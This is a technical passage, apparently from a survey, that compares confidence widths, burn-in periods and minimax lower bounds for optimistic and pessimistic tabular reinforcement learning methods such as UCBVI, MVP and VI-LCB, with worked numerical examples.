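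The law of total variance applies to the expected sum of variances, but the learner sees particular episodes. Azar and colleagues use Freedman's inequality to show that the sum over those episodes differs from its expectation by at most order $H^2\sqrt{KH}$, ignoring logarithms, which is smaller than $KH^2$ once $K$ exceeds $H$. The range term of the Bernstein width adds regret of order $H^2SA$, which hardly grows with the number of episodes.

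Applying Cauchy-Schwarz in this order multiplies the regret by an extra $\sqrt{\ln(8K)}$, which is about 3.7 for 100,000 episodes. Zamir and colleagues instead first add up $1/\sqrt n$ over the visits to each combination, which gives about $2\sqrt{N_h}$, and then apply Cauchy-Schwarz only across combinations. This avoids the extra logarithm but requires the variance to be the same at every visit, so they replace the learner's estimates with the fixed function $V^*$ beforehand.

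For the offline learner, the count is at least about $Kd_h^*(s)/C^*$, where $d_h^*(s)$ is the probability that the optimal policy is in state $s$ at step $h$. Weighting each width by this probability gives

$$\sum_{h,s} d_h^*(s)\,\sigma_h(s)\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{K d_h^*(s)}} = \sqrt{\frac{C^*}{K}}\sum_{h,s}\sqrt{d_h^*(s)}\,\sigma_h(s) \le \sqrt{\frac{C^*}{K}}\,\sqrt{HS}\,\sqrt{\sum_{h,s}d_h^*(s)\,\sigma_h^2(s)}.$$

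The last sum is the expected total of the next-state variances along the optimal policy's path, so it is at most $H^2/4$, and

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{H^3SC^*}{K}}.$$

In the running example, with $H = 10$, $S = 20$, $A = 5$, $K = 100{,}000$ and $C^* = 1.25$, the numbers change as follows:

| | Interactive, optimistic | Offline, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per episode, Hoeffding width | 3.2 | 1.6 |
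| Loss per episode, Bernstein width | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Episodes for a loss of 1, Hoeffding width | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Episodes for a loss of 1, Bernstein width | 100,000 | 25,000 |

Reducing the error by a factor of $\sqrt H$ reduces the required number of episodes by a factor of $H$. The number of transitions required offline falls from $H^5SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ to $H^4SC^*/\varepsilon^2$, the rate that Li and colleagues prove for VI-LCB.

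The constants in the proofs offset much of this gain. The sharper bonus raises the constant on UCBVI's leading term from 20 to 30. At $\delta = 0.01$, that term is about 880 per episode in the example, down from about 1,850, so the guarantee improves by a factor of 2.1 instead of 3.2. The guarantee of Li and colleagues is about 1,000 with their constants, and it falls below 10, the largest possible loss, only after about 1.5 billion episodes.

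### The pessimist's variance is not quite the right one

The law of total variance applies to the variance of a policy's true value function under the true transition probabilities, along paths generated by that policy. A learner has to compute its confidence width from estimates of both. VI-LCB uses the variance of its pessimistic values $\underline V_{h+1}$ under the empirical model $\hat P_h$, so the proof has to relate this variance to one that the law covers.

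Replacing the empirical model with the true one is the easier part. Li and colleagues show that, for any values between 0 and $H$ that are independent of the data behind $\hat P_h$,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_h}(V) \le 2\,\mathrm{Var}_{P_h}(V) + \frac{5H^2\ln(NH/\delta)}{3N_h(s,a)},$$

where $N$ is the total number of transitions. The factor 2 makes the width at most $\sqrt2$ times larger. The last term, once divided by the count and put under the root, is of the same order as the range term that the width already contains.

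The pessimistic values are harder to handle because they aren't the value function of any policy in the true environment. Let $B$ be the expected sum of widths along the optimal policy's path, so that the suboptimality is at most $2B$. Li and colleagues work out the argument for the discounted setting. With a fixed horizon, the same idea takes these steps, where every expectation follows the optimal policy:

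1. The variance of $\underline V_{h+1}$ is the average of its square minus the square of its average, $P_h(\underline V_{h+1}^2) - (P_h\underline V_{h+1})^2$. Summed over the episode and shifted by one step, the variances add up to at most the expected sum of $\underline V_h^2 - (P_h\underline V_{h+1})^2$.
2. This difference of squares factors into $(\underline V_h - P_h\underline V_{h+1})(\underline V_h + P_h\underline V_{h+1})$, and the second factor is at most $2H$.
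3. The pessimistic value is at least $r_h + \hat P_h\underline V_{h+1} - b_h$, and the estimation error is at most another $b_h$. Therefore $\underline V_h - P_h\underline V_{h+1} + 2b_h$ is never negative, and the product is at most $2H(\underline V_h - P_h\underline V_{h+1} + 2b_h)$.
4. Summed over the steps, the differences $\underline V_h - P_h\underline V_{h+1}$ telescope to $\underline V_1$, which is at most $H$. The total variance is at most $2H^2 + 4HB$.

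Putting this total into the Cauchy-Schwarz calculation leaves $B$ on both sides:

$$B \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{HSC^*}{K}}\,\sqrt{2H^2 + 4HB}.$$

The inequality limits $B$ even though $B$ appears on both sides. On the right, $B$ is under a square root, so the right side grows more slowly than the left. In the running example, the limit is 0.71 if we drop the term $4HB$ and 0.76 if we solve the full quadratic. With only 1,000 episodes, the limits are 7.1 and 13.7, and the second is larger than any possible loss.

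In general, solving for $B$ gives a bound of order $\sqrt{H^3SC^*/K} + H^2SC^*/K$. The second term is larger than the first only when $K$ is below about $HSC^*$. In that case the first term already exceeds $H$, so the bound would be uninformative even without the second term.

### The optimist's variance and its own regret

The proof for the interactive setting compares three value functions, which satisfy $\overline V \ge V^* \ge V^{\pi^k}$. Here $\overline V$ is the optimistic value function, $V^*$ is the optimal value function, and $V^{\pi^k}$ is the true value function of $\pi^k$, the policy in episode $k$. The law of total variance applies to $V^{\pi^k}$ because the learner follows $\pi^k$.

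Azar and colleagues bound the difference between the squares of $\overline V$ and $V^{\pi^k}$ by $2H$ times the gap between them. The gap at the first step of each episode, summed over episodes, is the regret measured against the learner's own optimistic estimates. Let $U$ be an upper bound on this sum that also holds at every later step. The gaps over all $H$ steps then add up to at most $HU$, and the total variance is at most about $KH^2 + 2H^2U$, apart from smaller terms. With separate transition probabilities for each step, this gives

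$$U \lesssim \sqrt{H^3SA\,(K + U)}.$$

$U$ is again on both sides, and the solution is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3SA$. Once the average loss per episode is below 1, $U$ is smaller than $K$, and having $U$ on both sides raises the bound by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$. In the running example, the bound per episode is 1.6 instead of 1.0, and after a million episodes it is 0.37 instead of 0.32.

The feedback is stronger than in the offline case because the gap enters once for each step, while the pessimistic argument telescopes over the episode. Replacing $\hat P_h$ with $P_h$ also adds more error. The optimistic values depend on the data, so Azar and colleagues sum the errors of all $S$ transition probabilities. The resulting term becomes smaller than the main one only after about $H^3S^2A$ episodes, which is two million in the example.

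Cassel and Rosenberg handle the feedback one step at a time. By the triangle inequality for standard deviations, the standard deviation of $V^*$ is at most that of $V^{\pi^k}$ plus that of the difference $V^* - V^{\pi^k}$. The difference lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H$ times its mean. By the AM-GM inequality, the difference therefore adds to the width at most $1/(3H)$ of the expected gap at the next step, plus a term of order $H^2/N_h$, ignoring logarithms. When similar terms from other parts of the proof are included, each step multiplies the later error by at most $1 + 1/H$, so the factor over $H$ steps stays below $e$.

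Their algorithm splits the observations of each state-action pair into groups, estimates the action value in each group, and uses a fixed quantile of these estimates, without computing a variance or a bonus. The problem is stated in terms of losses, so optimism means taking a low quantile. The group estimates vary more when the variance of the next-state value is larger, so the quantile moves further from the mean, as a Bernstein bonus would. The number of groups is large, though. In the running example with $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives 641 groups, and the algorithm uses the tenth-lowest estimate. A pair with 1,000 visits then has one or two observations in each group.

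### Why UCBVI needs its third bonus term

The conversions above show that the estimated variance is at most slightly too large, which gives the rate. The third term of UCBVI's bonus accounts for the opposite error, where the variance of the optimistic values is smaller than that of $V^*$.

In the one-coin environment, both states after step 1 start at the maximum value of 10, so the estimated variance is 0, while the true variance is 20.25.

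Azar and colleagues bridge the gap with an elementary inequality. For any two random variables, $\mathrm{Var}(X) \le 2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V^*) \le 2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(\overline V) + 2\,\hat P\left(\overline V - V^*\right)^2.$$

If half of the observed flips were heads, the last term in the example is 101, five times the variance it has to make up for. The learner doesn't know $V^*$, so the third bonus term uses the upper bound on $\overline V - V^*$ described earlier. The inequality also doubles the factor of 4 under the root in the width for $V^*$, which gives the 8 in both the variance term and the third term.

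The third term divides the squared gap by the visit count of the current pair. Both the gap and the width shrink as data accumulate, so the sum of these terms over all episodes grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$ and does not change the rate $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$.

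## How do the proofs cope with values estimated from the same data?

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities bound the error $(\hat P_h - P_h)V$ for a function $V$ that doesn't depend on the transitions used to estimate $P_h$. The optimal value function $V^*$ meets this condition, but the learner's own value function usually doesn't, because the learner computes it from the same episodes it uses to estimate the transitions. The known solutions to this problem give similar rates but differ greatly in how much data a learner needs before those rates hold.

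### How the estimated values depend on the transitions

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely next states, each worth 20. The learner has tried the action 100 times and has no other data on these states. On average, 37 of the states never come up. The learner is cautious and gives the value 0 to every state it has never seen. To keep the example simple, suppose it gives the other states their correct value.

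Every recorded transition led to a state that the learner has seen, so the empirical average of the learner's value estimates is 20. The true average of these estimates is about 12.7. The error of 7.3 is more than twice the Hoeffding width of 3.3 for 100 visits, and an error of this size occurs in nearly every dataset. For $V^*$, the error is zero because all 100 states have the same value.

A real penalty shrinks gradually as the visit count grows, but it causes an error in the same direction. Next states that came up too often by chance have more visits, smaller penalties and higher pessimistic values, so the learner overestimates the average value of the next state.

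When the transition probabilities differ from step to step, the learner estimates $\hat P_h$ from transitions at step $h$ and computes $V_{h+1}$ from separate random draws at step $h+1$ and later. The transitions at step $h$ affect $V_{h+1}$ only through the visit counts, which determine how many of those later draws each state receives. When one model serves all steps, the link is more direct because the same observations enter both $\hat P$ and the later values.

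### What UCBVI pays for splitting off $V^*$

The backward induction for optimism needs a valid width only for $V^*$, but the regret bound also contains the error for the optimistic value $\overline V$ itself. Azar and colleagues split that error into two parts:

$$(\hat P_h - P_h)\overline V_{h+1} = (\hat P_h - P_h)V^*_{h+1} + (\hat P_h - P_h)(\overline V_{h+1} - V^*_{h+1}).$$

The part with $V^*$ is no larger than the width. The rest is the correction term, which shrinks as $\overline V$ approaches $V^*$. Its second factor, $\overline V - V^*$, depends on the data, so Azar and colleagues bound the error of each transition probability separately. The resulting bound holds for every value function at once.

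After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, the error in the estimated probability of next state $s'$ is about $\sqrt{P(s')/n}$, without constants and logarithms. Its effect depends on how often the learner can expect to have reached $s'$ from this pair, which is $nP(s')$ times:

1. If $nP(s') \ge H^2$, the error is at most $P(s')/H$. All such states together contribute at most $1/H$ of the average gap $\overline V - V^*$ at the next step.
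2. If $nP(s') < H^2$, the error is at most $H/n$. The gap is at most $H$, so each such state contributes at most $H^2/n$, and all $S$ of them at most $SH^2/n$.

Frequently reached states multiply the gap by at most $1 + 1/H$ per step, and so by less than $e$ over the whole episode. Rarely reached states add a separate term to the regret. The sum of $1/n$ over all visits to one state-action pair grows only logarithmically, so with one transition model for all steps, the $SA$ pairs add $H^2S^2A$ up to logarithmic factors. With a separate model for each step, there are $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, and the term becomes $H^3S^2A$. The general conversion rule replaces $S$ with $SH$ and gives $H^4S^2A$, which is too large by a factor of $H$ because only $S$ states can follow at any one step.

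In the running example, with $H = 10$, $S = 20$, $A = 5$ and $K = 100{,}000$, the leading term $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ is 100,000. The extra term is 2 million, twice the largest possible regret, so the bound is vacuous at this sample size even ignoring constants.

The burn-in ends when the leading term overtakes such extra terms. With one transition model and $T = HK$ steps, UCBVI's leading term is $\sqrt{HSAT}$. It exceeds $H^2S^2A$ once

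$$T \ge H^3S^3A,$$

which is 40 million steps, or 4 million episodes, in the example. Azar and colleagues also require $SA \ge H$, so that a third term of order $H\sqrt T$ stays below the leading one. They believed that a more careful analysis could reduce $H^2S^2A$ to $HS^2A$, and they left open whether the leading rate could hold for small $T$.

Every method needs some minimum amount of data. With step-dependent transitions, the leading term $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ is below the trivial bound $HK$ only when $K$ exceeds $HSA$, which is 1,000 episodes in the example. A method without burn-in achieves the leading rate from that point on.

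### A tighter bound on the correction term

The original version of MVP, by Zhang and colleagues, still splits off $V^*$, but it saves a factor of $H$ on the correction term. It doesn't sort next states by how often the learner reaches them. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the errors of all $S$ probabilities together contribute at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,\mathrm{Var}_{P_h}(\overline V_{h+1} - V^*_{h+1})}{n}} + \frac{SH}{n}.$$

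The last term has $SH$ where UCBVI's analysis has $SH^2$. Summing it over visits to all $SAH$ combinations gives $H^2S^2A$ instead of $H^3S^2A$. The variance of the gap falls with the learner's regret, so the square-root term adds at most a term of the same order. In the running example, the extra term drops from 2 million to 200,000, which is still twice the leading term.

The factor $S^2$ remains because the proof still bounds the errors of individual transition probabilities. There are $S^2AH$ of these, and estimating them all accurately takes far more data than finding a good policy.

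### Keeping one value estimate as a reference

Another group of methods avoids $S^2$ by holding one value estimate constant. Let $V^{\text{ref}}$ be an estimate that the learner computes early and then leaves unchanged. The average value of the next state is

$$P_h\overline V_{h+1} = P_hV^{\text{ref}}_{h+1} + P_h(\overline V_{h+1} - V^{\text{ref}}_{h+1}).$$

The learner can estimate the average of $V^{\text{ref}}$ from all later visits, because $V^{\text{ref}}$ doesn't depend on them. The difference between the current value estimate and $V^{\text{ref}}$ keeps changing, so the learner estimates its average from recent visits only. Fewer visits are enough once this difference is small. If its range is 1 instead of 20, the learner needs only 1/400 as many visits for the same Hoeffding width.

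This technique is called variance reduction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 2013 method for speeding up stochastic optimization. It is especially useful in Q-learning, which updates action values directly from each observed transition and stores no empirical model. A Q-learner stores on the order of $SAH$ numbers (1,000 in the running example), while a model-based learner may need $S^2AH$ (20,000).

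The savings begin only when $V^{\text{ref}}$ is accurate, which takes a lot of data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) list the extra terms of earlier algorithms in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. For UCB-Adv, a reference-value method from 2020, the term still contains $S^2$ and grows with $H^{33/4}K^{1/4}$. The later Q-EarlySettled-Adv reduces it to $SAH^6$, which is linear in $S$ but equals 100 million in the running example.

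### Why updating less often removes the burn-in

The same 2023 paper drops the split around $V^*$. If all visit counts were known before learning began, $\overline V_{h+1}$ would be independent of the transitions at step $h$, and Freedman's inequality would apply to it directly. A union bound over all possible histories of the counts would then extend the result to whatever counts the learner reaches.

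UCBVI has too many possible histories for a union bound over them to be useful. It recomputes its model after every episode, and each episode can visit any of $SA$ pairs at each of $H$ steps, so there are up to $(SA)^{HK}$ histories, and the logarithm of this number is of order $HK$. With total next-state variance of order $KH^2$, the resulting bound is $\sqrt{KH^2 \cdot HK} = H^{3/2}K$, which is more than the learner could lose.

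MVP recomputes its model only when the visit count of some combination of state, action and step reaches a power of two. In 100,000 episodes, this happens at most 17 times for each combination. Zhang and colleagues call the record of which power of two each combination has reached, episode by episode, a profile. They prove that the number of possible profiles is at most

$$(4SAHK)^{SAH\log_2K + 1}.$$

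The logarithm of this number is of order $SAH$, up to logarithmic factors, and hardly grows with $K$. In the running example with 10 million episodes, the logarithm is about 570,000, compared with 460 million for all histories.

A logarithm of order $SAH$ would still make a single confidence interval about $\sqrt{SAH}$ times wider. The proof avoids this loss by bounding the sum of the errors over all $SAH$ combinations at once. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum is only about $\sqrt{SAH}$ times a typical error. The union bound multiplies this by another $\sqrt{SAH}$, which gives $SAH$ typical errors. Adding up the widths one by one gives a bound of the same size, because it allows for every error having the same sign.

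The algorithm needs a small change so that, when a count reaches a power of two, it estimates the transitions from only the second half of the visits instead of all of them. Each batch then consists of fresh draws, and the profile determines which batch is in use. However, just before the next update, the batch in use contains only about a quarter of all visits, so the leading term of the interval's width is up to twice as large as with all the data.

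For every $K \ge 1$, the resulting regret bound is the smaller of $HK$ and $\sqrt{H^3SAK \cdot L^5}$, up to a constant factor, where $L = \ln(SAHK/\delta)$.

The bound has no extra term with a higher power of $S$ or $H$, but its constants and logarithms are large. With the proof's constants, the bound for the running example at $\delta = 0.01$ falls below $HK$ only after roughly 300 trillion episodes.

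### Splitting a fixed dataset

Offline, the dependence affects the proof of pessimism, because the width must cover the error for the learner's own values $\underline V$. The simplest remedy, used by Xie and colleagues, splits the episodes into $H$ groups and uses a different group for each step. The values for step $h+1$ are then independent of the transitions at step $h$, but every count is $H$ times smaller.

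A reference value limits this cost. The learner can compute $V^{\text{ref}}$ from one part of the data and estimate its average from a second part, which it doesn't need to split by step. It then uses fresh samples for each step only to estimate the small difference $\underline V - V^{\text{ref}}$. Xie and colleagues' algorithm PEVI-Adv combines a reference value with pessimistic value iteration. To reach a suboptimality of $\varepsilon$, it needs

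$$\frac{H^4SC^*}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^{6.5}SC^*}{\varepsilon}$$

transitions, up to logarithms. The first term is the larger one only when $\varepsilon$ is below $H^{-2.5}$, and inserting this value gives a burn-in of $H^9SC^*$ transitions. For ten steps, the leading rate therefore begins at a loss of about 0.003 per episode, out of a possible 10.

Shi and colleagues apply a reference value to pessimistic Q-learning and reduce the second term to $H^5SC^*/\varepsilon$. The leading rate now holds for $\varepsilon \le 1/H$ (0.1 in the example), and the burn-in falls to $H^6SC^*$ transitions. Without a reference value, their pessimistic Q-learning needs $H^6SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, as many as value iteration with fresh samples for each step.

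Li and colleagues use two-fold subsampling, which takes the counts from one half of the episodes and the transitions from the other. They need neither $H$ groups nor a reference value. Two halves are enough because, with step-dependent transitions, the dependence arises only through the counts. The profile argument for interactive learning uses the same fact but needs no second dataset.

The advantage of subsampling over using fresh samples for each step grows with the horizon. In the running example, subsampling keeps about 740 of the 4,000 visits to each optimal pair, while splitting the data into ten groups, one for each step, would leave 400 in each group. With the same visit counts but 100 steps, subsampling keeps about 600, while 100 groups would leave 40 in each.

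### Leaving out one state

Two-fold subsampling doesn't help the discounted version of VI-LCB, which uses one transition model, estimated from the whole dataset, in every update. The records of a state therefore influence its own value, which influences the states that lead to it and follow it. Using fresh data for each update would be wasteful. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100,000 transitions, the formula of Li and colleagues gives about 131 updates, so each update would get about 760 transitions.

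Li and colleagues instead use a leave-one-out argument in the proof, which leaves the algorithm unchanged. We can illustrate it with one state-action pair from the machine example, running a good machine, with future rewards discounted by $\gamma = 0.9$ per day. The records contain ten such days, and the machine stayed good on seven of them. We assume the model is otherwise accurate and ignore the penalties, which the full proof includes.

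Repairing a worn machine is then the best choice, and the estimated values are 7.87 for a good machine and 7.09 for a worn one. Both depend on the ten records. If the machine had stayed good on five days instead of seven, the values would be 6.90 and 6.21. Bernstein's inequality therefore doesn't apply to them directly, and the argument takes a detour:

1. Delete every record that starts from a good machine. Replace the good state with an artificial one that pays a reward of $u$ every day and never changes. Its value is $u/(1-\gamma) = 10u$.
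2. Compute the value of a worn machine from the remaining records. Repairing it is worth $0.9 \times 10u = 9u$, and running it forever is worth 4, so its value is the larger of the two.
3. For any $u$ chosen in advance, neither value involves the ten records, so Bernstein's inequality applies. With $u = 0.79$, for example, the values are 7.9 and 7.11.
4. With $u = 0.787$, the artificial model has the same values as the learner's model. The good state enters the other equations only through its value, and this $u$ gives it the right one.
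5. The number 0.787 depends on the ten records, so the proof can't choose it in advance. It applies Bernstein's inequality to a whole grid of possible rewards, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, with a union bound over the 101 points.
6. The grid point nearest to 0.787 is 0.79, and its values differ from the learner's by less than 0.03. The bound for the grid point therefore holds for the learner's values too, with a small allowance for this difference.

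The estimation error is nearly the same for both sets of values. The true probability of staying good is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.7, so the error is 0.2 times the difference between the two values, which is 0.158 at the grid point and 0.157 for the learner's own values.

The argument works because the ten records affect the other states through a single number. A grid that fixes the values to within about $10^{-5}$ needs a million points, which raises the logarithm $\ln(2/\delta)$ at $\delta = 0.01$ from 5.3 to 19.1. An equally fine grid over the values of all 20 states would need $10^{120}$ points. The logarithm would then be about 280 and grow in proportion to $S$, which would bring back the factor $\sqrt S$ that the bound for $V^*$ avoids.

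The resulting inequality has the form of Bernstein's, but the constant on its variance term is 12 instead of $\sqrt2$. The discounted penalty uses $c = 144$, the square of 12, to account for this larger constant.

### Burn-in figures compared

The table lists the burn-in of each method, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column uses the running example, with $C^* = 1.25$ for the offline methods. UCBMQ, by Ménard and colleagues, is a variant of Q-learning with a momentum term.

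| Method | Burn-in | Episodes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Interactive** | | |
| UCBVI, one model for all steps | $H^3S^3A$ steps | 4 million |
| UCBVI | $H^3S^3A$ episodes | 40 million |
| UCB-Adv | $H^{27}S^6A^4$ episodes | $4 \times 10^{37}$ |
| Q-EarlySettled-Adv | $H^9SA$ episodes | 100 billion |
| UCBMQ | $H^5SA$ episodes | 10 million |
| MVP, original version | $HS^3A$ episodes | 400,000 |
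| MVP with separate batches | none | none |
| **Offline** | | |
| PEVI-Adv | $H^9SC^*$ transitions | 2.5 billion |
| Pessimistic Q-learning with a reference value | $H^6SC^*$ transitions | 2.5 million |
| VI-LCB with two-fold subsampling | none | none |

The best choice among the methods with burn-in depends on the problem. The original MVP has a shorter burn-in than UCBMQ when $S^2$ is smaller than $H^4$, as in the example, and a longer one when there are many states and few steps.

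Burn-in can also depend on parts of the data that don't matter for the optimal policy. Li and colleagues cite an offline method by Yin and Wang whose burn-in is $H^4/(SC^*d_{\min}^2)$ transitions, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest positive frequency with which the data visit any state-action pair at any step. If one irrelevant pair appears on average once in 100,000 episodes, the burn-in is 4 trillion transitions.

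The two methods in the table that have no burn-in both estimate a transition model. Chen and colleagues call it an open question whether a model-free method can match them at every sample size while still using less memory.

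## How close do these methods come to the smallest possible error?

Each rate so far is an upper bound on how much one particular method can lose. A lower bound applies to all methods, because for any method there is some problem of a given size on which it loses at least that much. A method whose upper bound matches the lower bound achieves the minimax rate.

For interactive learning, Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove that for every algorithm and every $K \ge HSA$ there is an environment in which the expected regret is at least

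$$\frac{1}{48\sqrt6}\sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

The rate itself was not new. Chi Jin and colleagues had stated it in 2018, but with only a sketch of the proof.

### Two environments that look alike

Suppose two environments differ only in one coin, which comes up heads with probability 0.5 in one and 0.55 in the other. A learner must decide from some tosses which environment it is in. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how well one toss separates the two cases on average, is 0.005 here, and it adds up over tosses. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two environments by at most the square root of half the total divergence.

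After 50 tosses, the total divergence is 0.25, and the probability of any given report differs by at most 0.35 between the two environments. If a learner reports that the coin is biased with probability $p$ when it is fair, it therefore does so with probability at most $p + 0.35$ when the coin is biased. Whatever $p$ is, the learner errs at least 32% of the time in one of the two environments. The divergence per toss is proportional to the square of the bias, so detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many tosses.

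To get a large regret, Domingues and colleagues hide the biased coin among many fair ones:

1. The agent begins in a waiting state and chooses when to leave it.
2. It then walks down a tree of states, where its actions determine which leaf it reaches.
3. In the leaf it takes one more action, which sends it to a good or a bad state for the rest of the episode. The good state pays 1 per step once the waiting period is over, and the bad state pays nothing.
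4. The chance of reaching the good state is one half, except for one secret combination of step, leaf and action, where it is $\frac12 + \varepsilon$.

Suppose an environment has nine states (the waiting, good and bad states, the root of the tree and five leaves), five actions and 30 steps, and the agent can leave the waiting state at any of ten times. There are $10 \times 5 \times 5 = 250$ combinations of leaving time, leaf and action, and the good state gives reward for 18 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.056$, the secret combination earns about 1.0 more reward on average than any other. Each episode tests one combination, so 10,000 episodes allow an average of 40 tests of each. The proof shows that, averaged over the 250 possible secrets, the learner uses the right combination in at most about half of its episodes, so it loses at least 5,000 units of reward in at least one of these environments.

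The same argument gives the general rate. With about $HSA$ combinations, each gets about $K/(HSA)$ tests, so the learner can't detect a bias much below $\sqrt{HSA/K}$. A learner that misses the bias loses up to $H$ times its size in each of $K$ episodes, so the lower bound is on the order of $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. If the transitions are the same at every step, it no longer matters when the learner leaves. Only about $SA$ combinations remain, and the lower bound falls to the order of $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$.

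### What the coverage coefficient does to the lower bound

For offline learning, Li and colleagues prove that some problems need on the order of $H^4SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, or $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, to reach a suboptimality of $\varepsilon$. Their theorem uses the clipped coefficient, so it also covers coefficients below 1, down to $8/S$.

Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, explain why $C^*$ takes the place of $A$. Their learner has more freedom than an offline one. It can play episodes itself, and it also knows a reference policy whose visits cover the optimal policy with coefficient $C^*$. They prove that for $C^* \ge 2$ it still needs at least

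$$\text{on the order of } \frac{H^3S\min\{C^*,A\}}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes.}$$

The hard environments contain about $HS$ separate choices among $A$ actions. The best action is always one of the first $\min\{C^*,A\}$, and the reference policy picks among these at random. With 20 actions and $C^* = 4$, the learner can use the reference policy to rule out 16 actions, but it can't tell from the policy which of the other four is best, so it must still test all four for each choice.

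If $C^*$ is below $A$, a learner therefore gets the best worst-case rate by collecting data with the reference policy and running a pessimistic algorithm on them. If $C^*$ is above $A$, it can ignore the reference policy and explore optimistically. Xie and colleagues call this surprising because it means that no mixture of the two approaches has a better worst-case rate. The result assumes that the reference policy covers the optimal one at every step. When coverage holds only up to some step, their hybrid algorithm can beat both approaches.

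### The upper bounds beside the lower bounds

The first table gives the regret of the interactive methods for large $K$, without constants. The logarithms in every row but the first come from a comparison by Zamir and colleagues. The last column compares each rate with $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ in the running example, where $H = 10$, $S = 20$, $A = 5$ and $K = 100{,}000$.

| Interactive method | Width | Regret for large $K$ | Ratio to $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ |
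|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI, simple bonus | Hoeffding | $\sqrt{H^4SAK}\,\log K$ | 36 |
| UCBVI, sharper bonus | Bernstein | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}\,\log K$ | 12 |
| UCB-Adv | Bernstein | $\sqrt{H^3SAK\log K} + \sqrt{H^3K\log^3K}$ | 7 |
| UCBMQ | Bernstein | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}\,(\log K)^{3/2}$ | 39 |
| MVP, original version | Bernstein | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}\,\log K$ | 12 |
| MVP with separate batches | Bernstein | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}\,(\log K)^{5/2}$ | 450 |
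| MORE-UCBVI | Bernstein | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | 1 |
| Lower bound | | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | 1 |

Every method with a Bernstein width has the same power of $H$ as the lower bound, so the older ones differ from it only by logarithmic factors, which can be large. MVP with separate batches, the method without burn-in, has the largest logarithmic factor in the table.

The offline table lists how many episodes each method needs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives this number for the running example, with a target loss of 0.1 per episode and $C^* = 1.25$.

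| Offline method | Width | Episodes for suboptimality $\varepsilon$ | Episodes for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB with $H$ groups of data | Hoeffding | $H^5SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ | 250 million |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | Hoeffding | $H^5SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ | 250 million |
| VPVI | Hoeffding | $H^4SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ | 25 million |
| PEVI-Adv | Bernstein | $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2 + H^{5.5}SC^*/\varepsilon$ | 82 million |
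| Pessimistic Q-learning with a reference value | Bernstein | $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2 + H^4SC^*/\varepsilon$ | 5 million |
| VI-LCB with two-fold subsampling | Bernstein | $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ | 2.5 million |
| Lower bound | | $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ | 2.5 million |

PEVI-Adv has the optimal leading term, but at this accuracy its second term is more than thirty times larger than the leading one, so its guarantee is weaker than that of VPVI with a Hoeffding width.

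### Where the remaining logarithm comes from

UCBVI's proof requires its confidence intervals to hold after every possible number of visits, and the union bound over visit counts puts $K$ into the logarithm. The failure probability $\delta$ makes the logarithm larger still. If an interval fails, the proof can only bound the regret by $HK$, so the bound on the expected regret includes a $\delta HK$ term. The learner sets $\delta$ to about $1/K$ to keep this term small.

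The bonus then contains $\ln(K/\delta) = 2\ln K$, which is 23 in the running example and does not change with the number of visits. The regret bound therefore has a factor of $\sqrt{23} \approx 4.8$.

A better proof for the same bonus would probably not remove the factor. Zamir and colleagues cite Kalvit and Zeevi's result on multi-armed bandits, where the standard optimistic algorithm also has a fixed logarithm in its bonus and actually incurs extra regret because of it.

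### How MORE-UCBVI removes it

Zamir and colleagues' algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, published in October 2026, keeps UCBVI's value iteration and changes the bonus. For large visit counts $n$, the bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{64\,\tilde\sigma^2}{n}\max\left\{1,\ \ln\frac{B}{n\tilde\sigma^2}\right\}}, \qquad B = \frac{HK}{SA},$$

where $\tilde\sigma^2$ is a deliberately generous estimate of the next-state variance. The idea of dividing by the count inside the logarithm comes from MOSS, a bandit algorithm that Audibert and Bubeck published in 2009. It makes sense because an estimate based on many visits is seldom far off. A failure at that stage costs little, and the learner can afford to let it happen more often.

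In the running example, $B$ is 10,000. With a variance of 4, the logarithm falls from 5.5 after ten visits to 3.2 after a hundred and 1 after a thousand, instead of staying at 23.

Such a narrow interval will sometimes miss the true value, so the proof needs to know by how much. Zamir and colleagues prove a version of Bernstein's inequality that holds at all sample sizes at once, without a union bound. Let the draws have variance $\sigma^2$ and differ from their mean by at most $c$. The width is

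$$\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{1}{n\delta}} + \frac{2c}{3n}\ln\frac{1}{n\delta},$$

with a logarithm that stops at 0. For any $\Delta > 0$, the probability that the sample mean plus this width ever falls below the true mean by $\Delta$ or more is at most

$$16\,\delta\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} + \frac{c}{\Delta}\right).$$

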